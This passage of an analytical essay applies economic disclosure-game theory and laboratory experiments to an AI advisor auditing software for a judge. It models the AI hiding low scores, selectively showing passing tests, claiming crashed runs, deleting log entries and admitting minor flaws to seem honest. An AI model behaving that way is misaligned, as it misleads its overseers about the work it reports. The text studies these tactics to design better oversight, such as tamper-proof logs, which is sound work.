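The drop from 0.58 to 0.47 was statistically significant, but the rise from 0.64 to 0.69 was not. On average, judges who faced an unflattering inference were slightly more generous to the advisor than a judge who always chose the middle would have been. They understood the rules, since about 98% of all guesses fell within the range the advisor had stated. They could also reason sceptically about intelligence ranks when the result was flattering.

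In a later version of the paper, Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that judges may complete the sceptical inference and then adjust their beliefs to suit themselves, or may stop reasoning early when they don't like where it leads. Something similar could happen in the audit if the judge hopes the software is safe, for instance because the judge's own company built it. This is an extrapolation, since a commercial hope may not affect people the way pride in their intelligence does.

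The advisors were usually vague in the direction that favoured them. Those who wanted a high guess said the number was "at least" its true value 68% of the time, and those who wanted a low guess said it was "at most" its true value 71% of the time. Such reports help an advisor only if the judge gives the advisor some benefit of the doubt. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) ran a similar game with six possible numbers. Hagenbach and Saucet report that advisors in that game followed almost exactly the same pattern, and that the judges' scepticism depended on the language available to advisors.

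### Why judges are too generous

Some judges in Jin and colleagues' experiment were confused. Even when the advisor proved a 5, judges in the fixed-role group guessed 4.71 on average. From such errors, Jin and colleagues estimated that 11.4% of judges in that group guessed at random. The share was 7.8% when roles changed and 4.6% when participants also got feedback.

This much confusion cannot explain the guesses about silence. If 11.4% of judges guessed at random, averaging 3, and the rest chose 1.5, the best available guess, the average would be 1.67, well below the 2.24 that Jin and colleagues observed. The 11.4% estimate leaves out five judges who guessed wrongly on more than three quarters of disclosed numbers, but counting them as random guessers raises the average only to about 1.8.

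Judges might also guess high out of kindness, since a higher guess earns the advisor more. Jin and colleagues attributed no more than 4% of decisions to such social preferences. They also had 26 participants at New York University guess withheld numbers again when no one else's earnings were at stake. The guesses should have fallen if kindness had been raising them, but they rose by 0.2 points, although the change was not statistically significant with so few participants.

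Naivety fits better, and economists have two standard accounts of it. In a *cursed equilibrium*, which Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005, people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. A fully cursed judge treats silence as uninformative and guesses 3. In a *level-k* model, people reason a limited number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at each higher level responds to players one level below. A level-1 judge who thinks that advisors disclose at random also guesses 3, so we can't tell from a guess of 3 which account is right.

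Jin and colleagues modelled each judge's belief as a mixture of the correct belief and the fully naive one. Adding naivety cut the average gap between predicted and actual errors from at least 1.2 points to at most 0.24. This comparison overstates the benefit of adding naivety, because the model without it predicts the errors judges would make if they could see the withheld numbers. The individual estimates are more informative. Most judges' beliefs were either nearly correct or nearly naive, so the average guess of about 2.25 doesn't describe a typical judge.

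If judges reason only a few steps deep, longer chains of reasoning should fail more often, but the evidence is mixed. One revision of the kind described earlier takes a judge from the average of 3 to 2 on the scale from 1 to 5, and from 5.5 to 3 on the scale from 1 to 10. The actual averages in comparable groups were 2.28 and 3.42, a little above these values, which is what we would expect from shallow reasoning. But Li and Schipper found only slightly more unraveling with two quality levels than with four, even though four require more steps, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their participants also had trouble applying what they had learned with two levels to the game with four, so a judge who learns to distrust silence in one setting may have to learn it again in another.

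The advisor's reasoning can fail too. Benndorf and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge with a computer that always reads silence correctly. Six participants played workers with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, and each could pay a fee to prove their productivity. The computer paid workers who supplied proof a wage equal to their own productivity, and paid the others the average productivity of their silent group. In equilibrium, every worker except the least productive supplies proof.

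With a fee of 100, the best worker gains from supplying proof even if nobody else does, getting 507 instead of the overall average of 483. The second-best worker would get 482 with proof, which is worthwhile only if the best worker also supplies it and the average of the silent group drops to 458. Each further worker has to expect all the better ones to supply proof, so the fifth needs five steps of reasoning. With a fee of 28, the top three gain from proof whatever the others do, and the next two need only two steps. In half of the conditions, Benndorf and colleagues removed the need to predict others' choices by giving participants five minutes to see one another's current choices and revise their own.

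| Share of the top five workers who supplied proof | Fee of 100 | Fee of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices hidden from one another | 55% | 78% |
| Choices visible and revisable | 67% | 95% |

None of the 11 fifth-ranked workers supplied proof when choices were hidden and the fee was high, but 10 of 11 did when choices were visible and the fee was low. With 10 to 12 groups in each condition, the effect of the fee was statistically significant and the effect of visibility was weakly significant. The lower fee also makes proof more profitable, so the workers' reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The experiment shows that disclosure can remain incomplete even when the judge makes no mistakes. A lone advisor has an easier task than these workers because it only has to predict how the judge will treat silence, which Jin and colleagues' advisors did well.

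### What a naive judge loses in the audit

The people in the experiments did better than the fully naive judge in the audit, whose average quadratic loss was 1. Suppose the AI withholds each score as often as Jin and colleagues' advisors did without feedback, and the judge responds to silence by guessing 2.26, the average in those groups. The judge's average loss is then about 0.43. With the withholding rates and guesses from the feedback group, it is about 0.32. Both figures are somewhat too low because real guesses varied around the average.

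Less than 0.1 of the 0.43 comes directly from rating silence too high. The rest would remain even if the judge rated silence at 1.77, the average of the withheld scores, because a single rating cannot match several different scores. Some of this remainder comes from the few 4s and 5s that advisors withheld against their own interest.

Most judges seem to be either nearly naive or nearly correct, and when an AI faces both kinds, the correct judges give the naive ones very little protection. Suppose the AI can't tell them apart and wants the highest average rating. Naive judges give a 3 when the AI is silent, and the others give the true average of the withheld scores. If fewer than a third of judges are naive, the AI proves every score above 1. The other judges then lose nothing, but a naive judge still rates software that deserves a 1 as a 3, for an average loss of 0.8.

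If more than half of judges are naive, the AI gains by hiding 2s as well. The naive judges' loss rises to 1. The others know that silence now means a 1 or a 2 and answer with 1.5, so they lose 0.1 despite reasoning correctly. If between a third and a half of judges are naive, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

A naive judge loses more when the AI is allowed to make vague statements. If the score is 2, the AI will say "at least 2", and a judge who takes the middle of the range will guess 3.5. If the AI does the same at every score, the judge's average loss is 1.5, which is 50% more than when the AI must choose between proof and silence. A rule against vague statements would therefore help a naive judge, though it would make no difference to a fully sceptical one.

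Hagenbach and Saucet's results give a rough idea of how much a judge's own hopes could add to the loss. Scepticism in their results averaged 0.58 for an arbitrary rank when the advisor wanted a low guess. A judge with that level of scepticism would have a loss of about 1.1 against this AI. When the sceptical reading was unflattering, the average was 0.47, which would raise the loss to about 1.7, not far below the 2 of a judge with no advisor.

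## Silence with an innocent explanation

The judges in Jin and colleagues' experiment knew that a silent advisor was hiding a number. But an AI that shares no audit results may not have any, perhaps because it ran out of time or lacked access to the code. It can say so, but an AI with a bad score can say the same thing, and the judge has no way to check.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) raised this problem for company managers. People commonly believe that managers hold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Unraveling implies that managers should publish it, yet they are often reluctant to. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) also modelled investors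 who cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and found that managers then disclose only part of what they know.

Suppose the AI in the software audit has the results with probability *p*, and the judge knows *p* but not whether the AI has them. If *p* is below 5/6, the AI hides scores of 1 and 2. If *p* is above 5/6, it hides only a score of 1, but the judge still rates silence above 1. At *p* = 0.9, for instance, that rating is about 1.7.

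### How much the advisor hides

Five possible scores are too few to show how gradually disclosure improves, so suppose instead that the score can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The judge again tries to estimate the score, and the AI wants the estimate to be as high as possible.

Suppose the AI proves scores above some threshold *t* and hides the rest. With probability 1 − *p* it is silent because it has no results, and the score then averages 1/2. With probability *pt* it is silent because its score is below *t*, and the score then averages *t*/2. The judge's best estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

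[(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

An AI with a score of exactly *t* must do equally well with proof and with silence, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Rearranging gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0. If *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*, the positive solution is

*t* = *s* / (1 + *s*)

We can also reach this number by following the chain of inferences from the original audit. Suppose *p* = 0.75 and the judge at first estimates 0.5 when the AI is silent. The AI then proves any score above 0.5, so the average score when it is silent falls to 0.35. Once the judge adopts that estimate, the AI also proves scores between 0.35 and 0.5, and the average falls to 0.334. The average settles at 1/3 because the cases in which the AI has no results still average 0.5, which keeps it from falling further.

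The table gives the judge's average quadratic loss as a percentage of the loss with no advisor, which is 1/12 on this scale. The last column shows what the loss would be if the AI disclosed every result it had.

| Chance *p* that the AI has results | Threshold *t* | How often the AI is silent | Judge's loss | Loss if the AI hid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 44% | 25% |
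| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 3.3% | 1% |

A small chance that the AI lacks results lets it hide a score much more often than it lacks one. The AI is silent with probability *s*, and *s* is also the share of silences that are honest. At *p* = 0.99, the AI lacks results in 1 case out of 100 but is silent in 10, and in 9 of those 10 it is hiding a score.

Full disclosure can't be an equilibrium at any *p* below 1. If the judge expected it, they would take silence to mean that the AI had no results, and would estimate 0.5. Every AI with a score below 0.5 would then prefer to stay silent. As *p* approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0, and the limit is Grossman and Milgrom's result, as *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) points out. But the threshold falls slowly because of the square root. To reduce the share of scores that the AI hides from 9%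 to 1%, the chance that it lacks results has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

### How sceptical the judge should be

A judge could get the AI to disclose every result by answering silence with an estimate of 0, but this also punishes an AI that has nothing to disclose. At *p* = 0.75, a quarter of programs would get an estimate of 0 even though their scores average 0.5, and the judge's loss would be the same as with no advisor. A credulous judge who always answered silence with 0.5 would have 62.5% of that loss. The equilibrium estimate of 1/3 reduces the loss to 44% of the no-advisor level, and no other fixed answer to silence does better, even if the judge could commit to it in advance.

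The judge still assumes the worst, in a sense. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that any disclosure plan could justify, a result from Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011). The judge can find it by considering every plan the AI might follow and picking the one that makes silence look worst. But this requires knowing *p* and how common each score is, whereas the judge only had to know which score was lowest when the AI certainly had the evidence.

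The threshold also depends on what else the judge knows. Suppose *p* = 0.5 and the AI has stayed silent about a score of 0.3, which is below its threshold of 0.41. The judge then learns from another source that the score is below 0.5. This halves the range of possible scores, so the threshold also halves, to 0.21, and the AI now gains by proving its score. Jung and Kwon describe this pattern among managers, who may respond to bad news from outside by disclosing that things are not as bad as investors feared. The late disclosure also reveals that they had been withholding information.

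Such outside news helps because it lowers the top of the range. Making the outcome more uncertain does not help by itself. Smith shows that when the firm's value follows a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure does not depend on the distribution's average or spread. A wider spread leaves fewer values above any given threshold below the average, but it also makes investors think worse of silence, and the two effects cancel.

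### When disclosure has a cost

In Verrecchia (1983), by contrast, the advisor certainly has the evidence but may withhold it because disclosing it would do the advisor some harm. A company might have to pay an auditor or reveal information its competitors could use. An AI might have a similar reason to withhold a proof if its training penalised long answers and the proof took many pages.

Suppose that proving a score lowers the AI's payoff by *c*, measured on the same scale as the estimate. If the AI hides every score below a threshold *T*, the judge's estimate after silence is *T*/2. At the threshold, the payoff from proof, *T* − *c*, equals the payoff from silence, *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. The AI hides the bottom fifth of scores when *c* is 0.1 and the bottom half when *c* is 0.25. Once *c* reaches 0.5, it never discloses anything. In the original audit, the chain still ran to the end if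 *c* was less than half a rating point, because the gaps between scores were too large for a small *c* to offset.

A disclosure cost harms the judge's estimate much less than doubt about whether the evidence exists. With a cost of 0.1, the judge's loss is only 0.8% of the loss without an advisor, because silence proves that the score is between 0 and 0.2. In Dye's model, the AI also hides the bottom fifth of scores when *p*, the probability that it has evidence, is about 0.94. But the judge's loss is then 16% of the loss without an advisor, because a silent AI might simply have no results for software that deserves a 1.

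The cost of disclosure falls mainly on the AI advisor. Smith points out that disclosure can't raise the judge's average estimate, because the judge's estimates are right on average whatever the AI reveals. With a cost of 0.1, the AI incurs it 80% of the time for no overall gain. The AI would be better off if it could commit to never disclosing, but without that commitment, an AI with a high score will always want to prove that score.

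The cost of disclosing evidence can also depend on what the evidence shows. A company that publishes good news about demand may attract competitors. Smith reports that Wagenhofer (1990) found equilibria in this kind of setting where the firm discloses only moderate values. In those equilibria, a judge who assumed that silence always hid the lowest values would be wrong.

Smith suggests matching the model to the case. Companies that redact contracts clearly have the information, so cost more likely explains their silence. A drug company's trial results arrive at times that outsiders don't know, which fits Dye's model better. Neither model explains why managers often volunteer bad news. They may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued if they wait, but both models assume that managers care only about the current share price.

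### When the judge doesn't know what the advisor wants

Scepticism also requires the judge to know which news the advisor would hide. *Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain* (Wolinsky, 2003) studies an expert whose preferences the decision maker does not know. The same 0-to-1 scale shows how much harm this uncertainty can do.

Suppose the AI is certain to have the results and can either prove its exact score at no cost or stay silent. With probability *h* it wants a high estimate, and otherwise a low one. If the judge estimates *r* when the AI is silent, an AI that wants a high estimate hides scores below *r*, and one that wants a low estimate hides scores above *r*. The estimate *r* equals the average hidden score only if *r*/(1 − *r*) equals the square root of (1 − *h*)/*h*.

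If both aims are equally likely, *r* is 0.5 and the judge's loss is half of the loss without an advisor, as in the five-score audit. If *h* is 0.9, *r* is 0.25 and the loss is 22.5% of the loss without an advisor. An AI with the less likely aim hides three quarters of all scores, including the best ones, because the judge thinks silence probably means a low score. At *h* = 0.99 the loss is 3.3%, the same as in Dye's model at *p* = 0.99. In this example, a 1% doubt about what the AI wants is as harmful as a 1% doubt about whether it has the evidence.

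An advisor's aims may be unclear even when everyone knows it wants to maximise profit. Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, studied two competing firms that might each learn whether demand is high or low. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each usually wants to reveal low demand and hide high demand so that its rival produces less. If they compete on price, each wants to reveal high demand so that its rival charges more.

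Participants in Jansen and Pollak's experiment followed both patterns, disclosing low demand significantly more often when they chose quantities and high demand significantly more often when they chose prices. A judge would therefore have to know how the firms compete to tell what a silent firm is hiding. Even this may not be enough, because in the theory a quantity-setting firm may reveal only high demand if low demand is very likely and its rival is much better informed.

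### Experiments with sellers who may not know

*Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (King and Wallin, 1991) tested Dye's model in laboratory markets. *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?* (Ueeda, 2001) describes the design. A seller offered an asset with eight equally likely values, from 15 to 85 in steps of 10. The chance that the seller had no information was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and trading lasted 50 periods.

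For these values, Dye's model implies that the seller hides at most the lowest value when certain to be informed, the lowest two when the chance of ignorance is 0.1, and the lowest three when it is 0.3. King and Wallin's sellers did not match these predictions exactly, but they hid a wider range of values as ignorance became more likely.

Some of the withholding had nothing to do with possible ignorance, since Ueeda calculates that sellers stayed silent in 8 of 34 cases where the theory predicted full disclosure. The change in silence between conditions is therefore better evidence for Dye's model than the amount of silence in any one condition. Sellers disclosed in 128 of 134 cases in an earlier experiment by King and Wallin, where they were always informed and there were only three possible values. The short scale may not explain that high rate, because varying the number of values made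 little difference across 16 of Ueeda's own markets.

*Information management and valuation* (Dickhaut, Ledyard and colleagues, 2003) extended the test to sellers who might have only part of the information and could send partially informative messages. Their position is closer to that of an AI that has finished some of its tests and can choose how much to report.

Verrecchia's model has proved harder to test. Chow and colleagues (1996) ran 39 markets with asset values from 0 to 200, some with a disclosure cost and some without. According to Ueeda, sellers withheld 41.7% of the time in the later periods even when disclosure was free, partly because some buyers kept bidding too much for assets of undisclosed value. This makes it hard to tell how much a disclosure cost adds to withholding. Ueeda also suspects that the pay was too low to motivate the buyers, who earned an average of $7.76 for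 a three-hour session.

### Logs of what the AI examined

In Dye's model the AI can hide a bad score only because the judge doesn't know whether it ran the test. The judge can check this in a log if the software that runs the tests records each completed run and the AI can't alter the record. If the log shows a run, *p* is 1 for that program, so the judge can estimate 0 if the AI stays silent, which gives the AI a reason to prove any higher score. If the log shows no run, the judge estimates 0.5, so the AI isn't penalised for having no result to disclose.

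When tests are run for 75% of programs, the log cuts the judge's loss from 44% to 25% of what it would be without an advisor. All the remaining loss comes from untested programs, so an opponent with no further evidence could not reduce it. The log doesn't have to include the test results, since the AI will supply them.

An incomplete log helps too. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The firm withholds less as investors become more likely to learn this. In the example with *p* = 0.75, suppose the log captures half of all completed runs and the AI must decide what to disclose before it knows whether the log captured this one. The threshold then falls from 0.33 to 0.26. If the log captures 90% of runs, the threshold falls to 0.09.

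But a more complete log makes a missing entry more reassuring. When the AI is silent and no entry appears, the judge's estimate is 0.33 with no log, 0.40 with a log that captures half of the runs, and 0.49 with one that captures 90%. An AI that could delete its entry would therefore gain more by doing so when the log is more complete. Ebert and Schneider (2017) find no simple answer to whether better-informed investors lead firms to disclose more, because learning that a firm has information interacts with judging what that information is.

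The log must also show that the AI obtained a result, not only that it started the test. If 1% of recorded runs crash without producing a score and the log doesn't show which, *p* is 0.99 and the AI can still hide the lowest 9% of scores by claiming that the run crashed.

Even with a perfect log, the judge still has to draw the right conclusion from silence, and many judges in Jin and colleagues' experiment failed to do this without feedback. A log of completed tests also does not stop an AI from avoiding a test it expects to go badly.

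## Selected evidence and a judge who can check only part of it

A complete log of an AI's tests is of little use to a judge who has time to check only a few of them. An AI that wants a high rating will show the judge the tests that went well, which is called selective disclosure. Every result it shows is genuine, and the judge knows that others exist. But the judge can't treat the missing results as bad news in the usual way, because most of them would be left out even if they were good.

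### Three tests out of ten

Suppose the software is good or bad with equal probability. Each test passes with probability 0.8 if the software is good and 0.5 if it is bad. The AI has run ten tests and may show the judge three of them. The judge knows that ten were run. The judge then states the probability that the software is good, and the AI tries to make this probability as high as possible.

If the judge picks three tests at random and all three passed, the judge's belief that the software is good should rise from 0.50 to about 0.80. Good software passes all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and bad software with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and 0.512/(0.512 + 0.125) is about 0.80.

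Three passes are much weaker evidence when the AI picked them. They show only that at least three of the ten tests passed, which happens 99.99% of the time with good software and 94.5% of the time with bad software. The judge's belief that the software is good should rise only to 0.9999/(0.9999 + 0.9453), or about 0.51. A naive judge who treats the chosen passes as a random sample gives nearly all bad software a 0.80 probability of being good, and has a quadratic loss about a third higher than a judge with no advice.

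The judge may also hear from an opponent that has seen the same ten results, wants the judge's belief that the software is good to be low, and may show up to three failures. If the opponent shows three, the judge knows that between three and seven tests passed. That happens with 32% of good software and 89% of bad software, so the judge's belief falls to about 0.27. If the opponent can't find three failures, at least eight tests passed, which happens with 68% of good software but only 5% of bad software. The judge's belief then rises to about 0.93 on average. This helps good software far more than anything the AI could show. However, the judge's belief still falls to about 0.27 for the roughly one third of good programs that have three or more failures.

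The table compares these arrangements with some others. It gives the judge's average quadratic loss as a percentage of the loss with no advice.

| Results the judge sees | Loss |
|---|---|
| Three chosen by the AI | 97% |
| Three drawn at random | 75% |
| Six chosen by the AI | 60% |
| Six drawn at random | 58% |
| Three chosen by the AI, up to three by the opponent | 57% |
| All ten | 43% |

The opponent cuts the loss from 97% to 57%, but it also gives the judge up to three more results to read. A judge who can read six results does almost as well without an opponent, either by letting the AI show all six or by drawing six at random.

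When a judge can read only three test results, who picks them matters a great deal. If the opponent were the only advisor, the loss would be 58%, so the AI's three passes add almost nothing to the opponent's three failures, because bad software nearly always passes at least three tests, while good software usually fails fewer than three. Harder tests would reverse the advantage. If good software passed each test with probability 0.5 and bad software with probability 0.2, three passes chosen by the AI would raise the judge's belief that the software is good to 0.75, and the AI alone would reduce the loss to 58%.

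The loss also depends on how many tests the AI has run. If it has run only four of the original tests and picks three to show, the loss is 72%, slightly less than with three random results. Bad software often can't pass three tests out of four, so the judge learns a lot when one of the results shown isn't a pass. With five tests the loss is back to 75%, and it keeps rising as the number of tests grows.

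### The best rule for a judge who can check one claim

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study how a judge should decide whether to accept or reject a request when an advisor knows two facts and the judge can check only one of them. The advisor always wants the judge to accept.

In one of their examples, adapted to the audit, the software has a security score and a reliability score. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge wants to approve the software if the two scores add up to at least 1.

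An obvious rule is to approve if the AI can prove that either score is above 1/2. This rule never rejects software that deserves approval, but it approves too much and is wrong a quarter of the time. Raising the bar to some higher threshold *t* creates two kinds of error:

- The judge rejects deserving software when both scores are below *t* but add up to at least 1. This has probability (2*t* − 1)²/2.
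- The judge approves undeserving software when one score is above *t* but the other is too low. This has probability (1 − *t*)².

The sum of the two error rates is smallest at *t* = 2/3, where the judge is wrong one time in six. The judge then rejects software with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 but approves software with scores of 0.7 and 0.1.

No other rule does better, including rules that check a score at random. Software scoring (0.6, 0.6) deserves approval, but software scoring (0.27, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.27) doesn't. The AI can say the same things on behalf of all three programs. Whichever score the judge checks, one of the undeserving programs has the same value there as the deserving one. The judge therefore can't approve the deserving program without sometimes approving one of the others, and the three error probabilities add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that half of all possible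 programs can be sorted into such trios without overlap. The judge must err on at least a third of that half, or one sixth of all programs.

The judge also doesn't need to promise to follow this rule. Suppose the AI always shows the higher of the two scores. If the judge sees a score of *t*, the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *t*, so the total is at least 1 with probability (2*t* − 1)/*t*. This probability is more than one half exactly when *t* is above 2/3, so the judge wants to approve in just those cases.

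In other examples, the judge does better by checking at random. Suppose there are three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the judge wants to approve if at least two are true. The best fixed rules, such as approving if the AI can prove either of the first two facts, are wrong a quarter of the time. The judge can instead ask the AI to name two true facts, then toss a coin to decide which one to check. Exactly one fact is true with probability 3/8, and the judge then wrongly approves half the time, so the overall chance of error is 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16. The coin helps because the AI has to make both claims before it knows which one the judge will check.

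In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the advisor decides which evidence to show, and the judge can't choose what to check. Randomizing doesn't help the judge, but being selective about what counts as evidence can. Suppose there are five yes-or-no facts, the judge wants to approve if at least three are true, and the advisor can show only two. A judge who accepts any two true facts is wrong whenever exactly two are true, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible cases.

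The judge does better by splitting the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only a pair from the same group. Among any three true facts, at least two are in the same group, so deserving software is always accepted. Of the ten cases with exactly two true facts, only four have both in the same group. The judge is therefore wrong in 4 of the 32 possible cases, which Glazer and Rubinstein prove is the minimum. The grouping can be arbitrary. The rule works because undeserving software is less likely to have two true facts in the same group.

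### When promising a rule in advance gains nothing

A developer could publish such a rule and bind the judge to it. This might seem to help the judge, since the rule could then include responses that the judge would not want to carry out later.

*Evidence Games*, by Hart, Kremer and Perry, compares a judge who chooses a rating after seeing the evidence with one who commits beforehand to a rating for every possible disclosure. It gives conditions under which both judges get the same outcome. The AI must want the highest rating whatever the truth, and it must be able to disclose everything it holds. Whatever the judge believes, the judge's expected payoff must rise up to a single best rating and fall beyond it, as it does with quadratic loss. Full disclosure must also have a slight advantage, so that an AI with nothing to gain from withholding evidence discloses all of it. Without that advantage,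 there may be other equilibria that are worse for the judge.

The audit in which the AI might have no results was a case of this kind, so commitment gained the judge nothing there. If the AI can show only a limited number of results, the condition that it can disclose everything fails. But for yes-or-no decisions with finitely many possible states, Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper proves that a judge never needs commitment to carry out the best rule.

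Ben‐Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms With Evidence*, extended the idea to a class of problems with several advisors who each hold evidence. In these problems, the judge does as well without commitment as with the best binding rule, and gains nothing by randomising. This is consistent with the coin toss above, because the coin decides which claim the judge checks, while in this model the advisors choose which evidence to present.

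Glazer and Rubinstein show that the condition on the judge's payoff matters by giving a counterexample with three possible decisions, which we restate here in terms of software. The software has a flaw with probability 0.6. The AI can prove a flaw if there is one, but it can't prove that there is none. The judge can release the software to everyone, restrict it to internal use, or scrap it. Releasing flawless software or restricting flawed software is worth 1 to the judge, releasing flawed software or restricting flawless software is worth −1, and scrapping is worth 0. The AI prefers release to restriction and restriction to scrapping.

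A judge who can make a binding promise should promise to restrict the software if the AI proves a flaw and scrap it otherwise. The AI then reveals every flaw, and the judge earns 0.6 on average. Without a binding promise, the AI won't reveal every flaw. If it did, its silence would mean that the software is flawless, so the judge would want to release it, and the AI would then stay silent about flaws too. In equilibrium the judge earns only 0.2. The judge's payoff has two peaks when the software is flawless, because release is best but scrapping is better than the intermediate option of restriction.

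Commitment can also be valuable when disclosure is costly. *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* (Honryo 2012) models an advisor who shows evidence one piece at a time, where each piece has a cost for the advisor and delay has a cost for the judge. A judge who commits to accepting with certain probabilities at each stage can discourage advisors with weak evidence from trying, which saves costs on both sides. A simpler promise, to accept after a fixed number of good pieces, helps the judge when the advisor's cost per piece is low, but can leave the judge worse off than no promise when that cost is high.

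### Advisors that might be honest

So far the judge has known how much evidence exists and which option the AI favours. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) drops both assumptions. A judge chooses between two options with help from an expert who has arguments for each. The expert can't invent arguments but can leave some out, and the judge doesn't know how many the expert has. The judge also doesn't know whether the expert is honest and reveals everything or is biased towards one option.

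Dziuda wanted to explain why biased advisors often volunteer facts that hurt their case. She cites an advertisement in which the seller of the dBase IV database software admitted that it cost more than competing products and handled errors worse. In her model, a biased expert makes such admissions to pass for an honest one, because honest experts rarely have arguments on only one side.

Suppose half of AIs are honest, and the AI has ten facts in favour of the software and zero to ten against it, with every number equally likely. The judge wants to estimate the share of all the facts that are favourable. If we treat the number of unfavourable facts as continuous, a biased AI reveals all ten favourable facts and at most about 3.6 unfavourable ones. The judge's estimate is 0.74 for every report in this range.

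The cutoff is 3.6 unfavourable facts because an honest AI with exactly that many has a true favourable share of 0.74 (10/13.6), which equals the average true share across all reports below the cutoff. Honest AIs send 26% of those reports and have an average true share of 0.85, while biased AIs send the rest and average 0.69. An AI that admitted to more than 3.6 unfavourable facts would get a lower estimate, so only honest AIs do.

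A judge therefore can't conclude much from an AI mentioning a few weaknesses. This problem gets worse when the judge has more reason to trust the AI. If 80% of AIs are honest, biased ones reveal at most 2.6 unfavourable facts, and the judge's estimate is 0.79. In Dziuda's model, a judge who doesn't know which option a biased expert would favour completely ignores reports with few arguments.

Dziuda also found that a judge may prefer a less informed expert. If an expert sees only a few of the relevant arguments, the judge can better estimate how many the expert is holding back. When the expert is probably biased, this advantage can outweigh the loss of information.

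### How people handle partial checks

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) tested the example with two scores on 192 participants over 30 rounds. The advisor saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and the judge was supposed to accept if the numbers added up to at least 11. The advisor stated both values, truthfully or not, and the judge saw one card before deciding. The judge chose which card to see in half of the sessions, and the advisor chose in the other half.

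In theory, the best equilibrium for the judge is the same in both versions. The judge accepts only if the higher card is at least 7, and is right about 81% of the time.

| | Advisor chooses the card | Judge chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| Bad hands that advisors misreported | 80% | 81% |
| Higher card (or higher claim) chosen, when the advisor claimed a good hand | 96% | 65% |
| Correct decisions by judges | 76.7% | 78.2% |
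| Correct decisions if judges had followed the best rule | 82.2% | 84.4% |

Letting judges choose which card to check did not significantly change how often they were right. In a second experiment with 180 participants and a threshold of 9, judges were right 87% of the time when they chose the card and 83% when they did not, a difference that was only weakly significant.

In the main experiment, judges in both groups did only slightly better than the 75% they could expect from looking at one card and ignoring what the advisor said. Burdea and colleagues calculated that, given how the advisors actually behaved, Glazer and Rubinstein's rule would have earned the judges more than 98% of what the best possible strategy would have earned. The judges' mistakes hurt their results more than the lack of control did. For instance, when the advisor chose the card, judges were inconsistent about whether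 to accept a 6 or a 7.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran an experiment close to the ten-test example. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. Each ball carried a grade from A to D, and 45% of the balls in a red urn were As, compared with 10% in a yellow one. The advisor saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to the judge, who knew how many balls the advisor had. The judge then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the advisor earned more when that estimate was higher. The 414 participants played 30 rounds each.

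The table shows correlations with the true colour in the last 15 rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean the judge always learned the colour. The middle column shows how well an ideal judge could have done with what the advisors disclosed.

| Balls the advisor could show | Theory | Ideal judge | Actual judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
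| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Most advisors selected balls as the theory predicts, and 56% followed the predicted strategy exactly in at least four fifths of these rounds. When advisors had no more balls than they could show, they withheld about a third of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they showed nearly as many as they were allowed because they had plenty of good ones.

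In the three conditions for which Farina and colleagues report the share, between 9% and 18% of advisors showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call them deception averse. These advisors earned much less than the others, and they are the main reason disclosures from 50 balls were more informative than predicted. An AI that cares only about the rating would not be averse to deception, so the theoretical figures may be a better guide to its behaviour.

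Judges became more sceptical when advisors had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough. After seeing a single A, they put the probability of red at 0.82 on average if the advisor had only one ball and 0.64 if the advisor had 50. If every advisor with 50 balls had shown the best one, the right answer would have been about 0.50. Judges overestimated the probability of red by 10 to 12 percentage points in three of the four conditions that allowed selection, and by 5 to 7 points in the two that did not. Their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for missing evidence, but selected evidence did more harm because judges encountered it far more often.

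Another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, allowed advisors to disclose two attributes instead of one. The advisors revealed more unfavourable information because they expected a judge who saw only one attribute to be suspicious about the other. But the judges did not become more suspicious.

### Remedies that need no opponent

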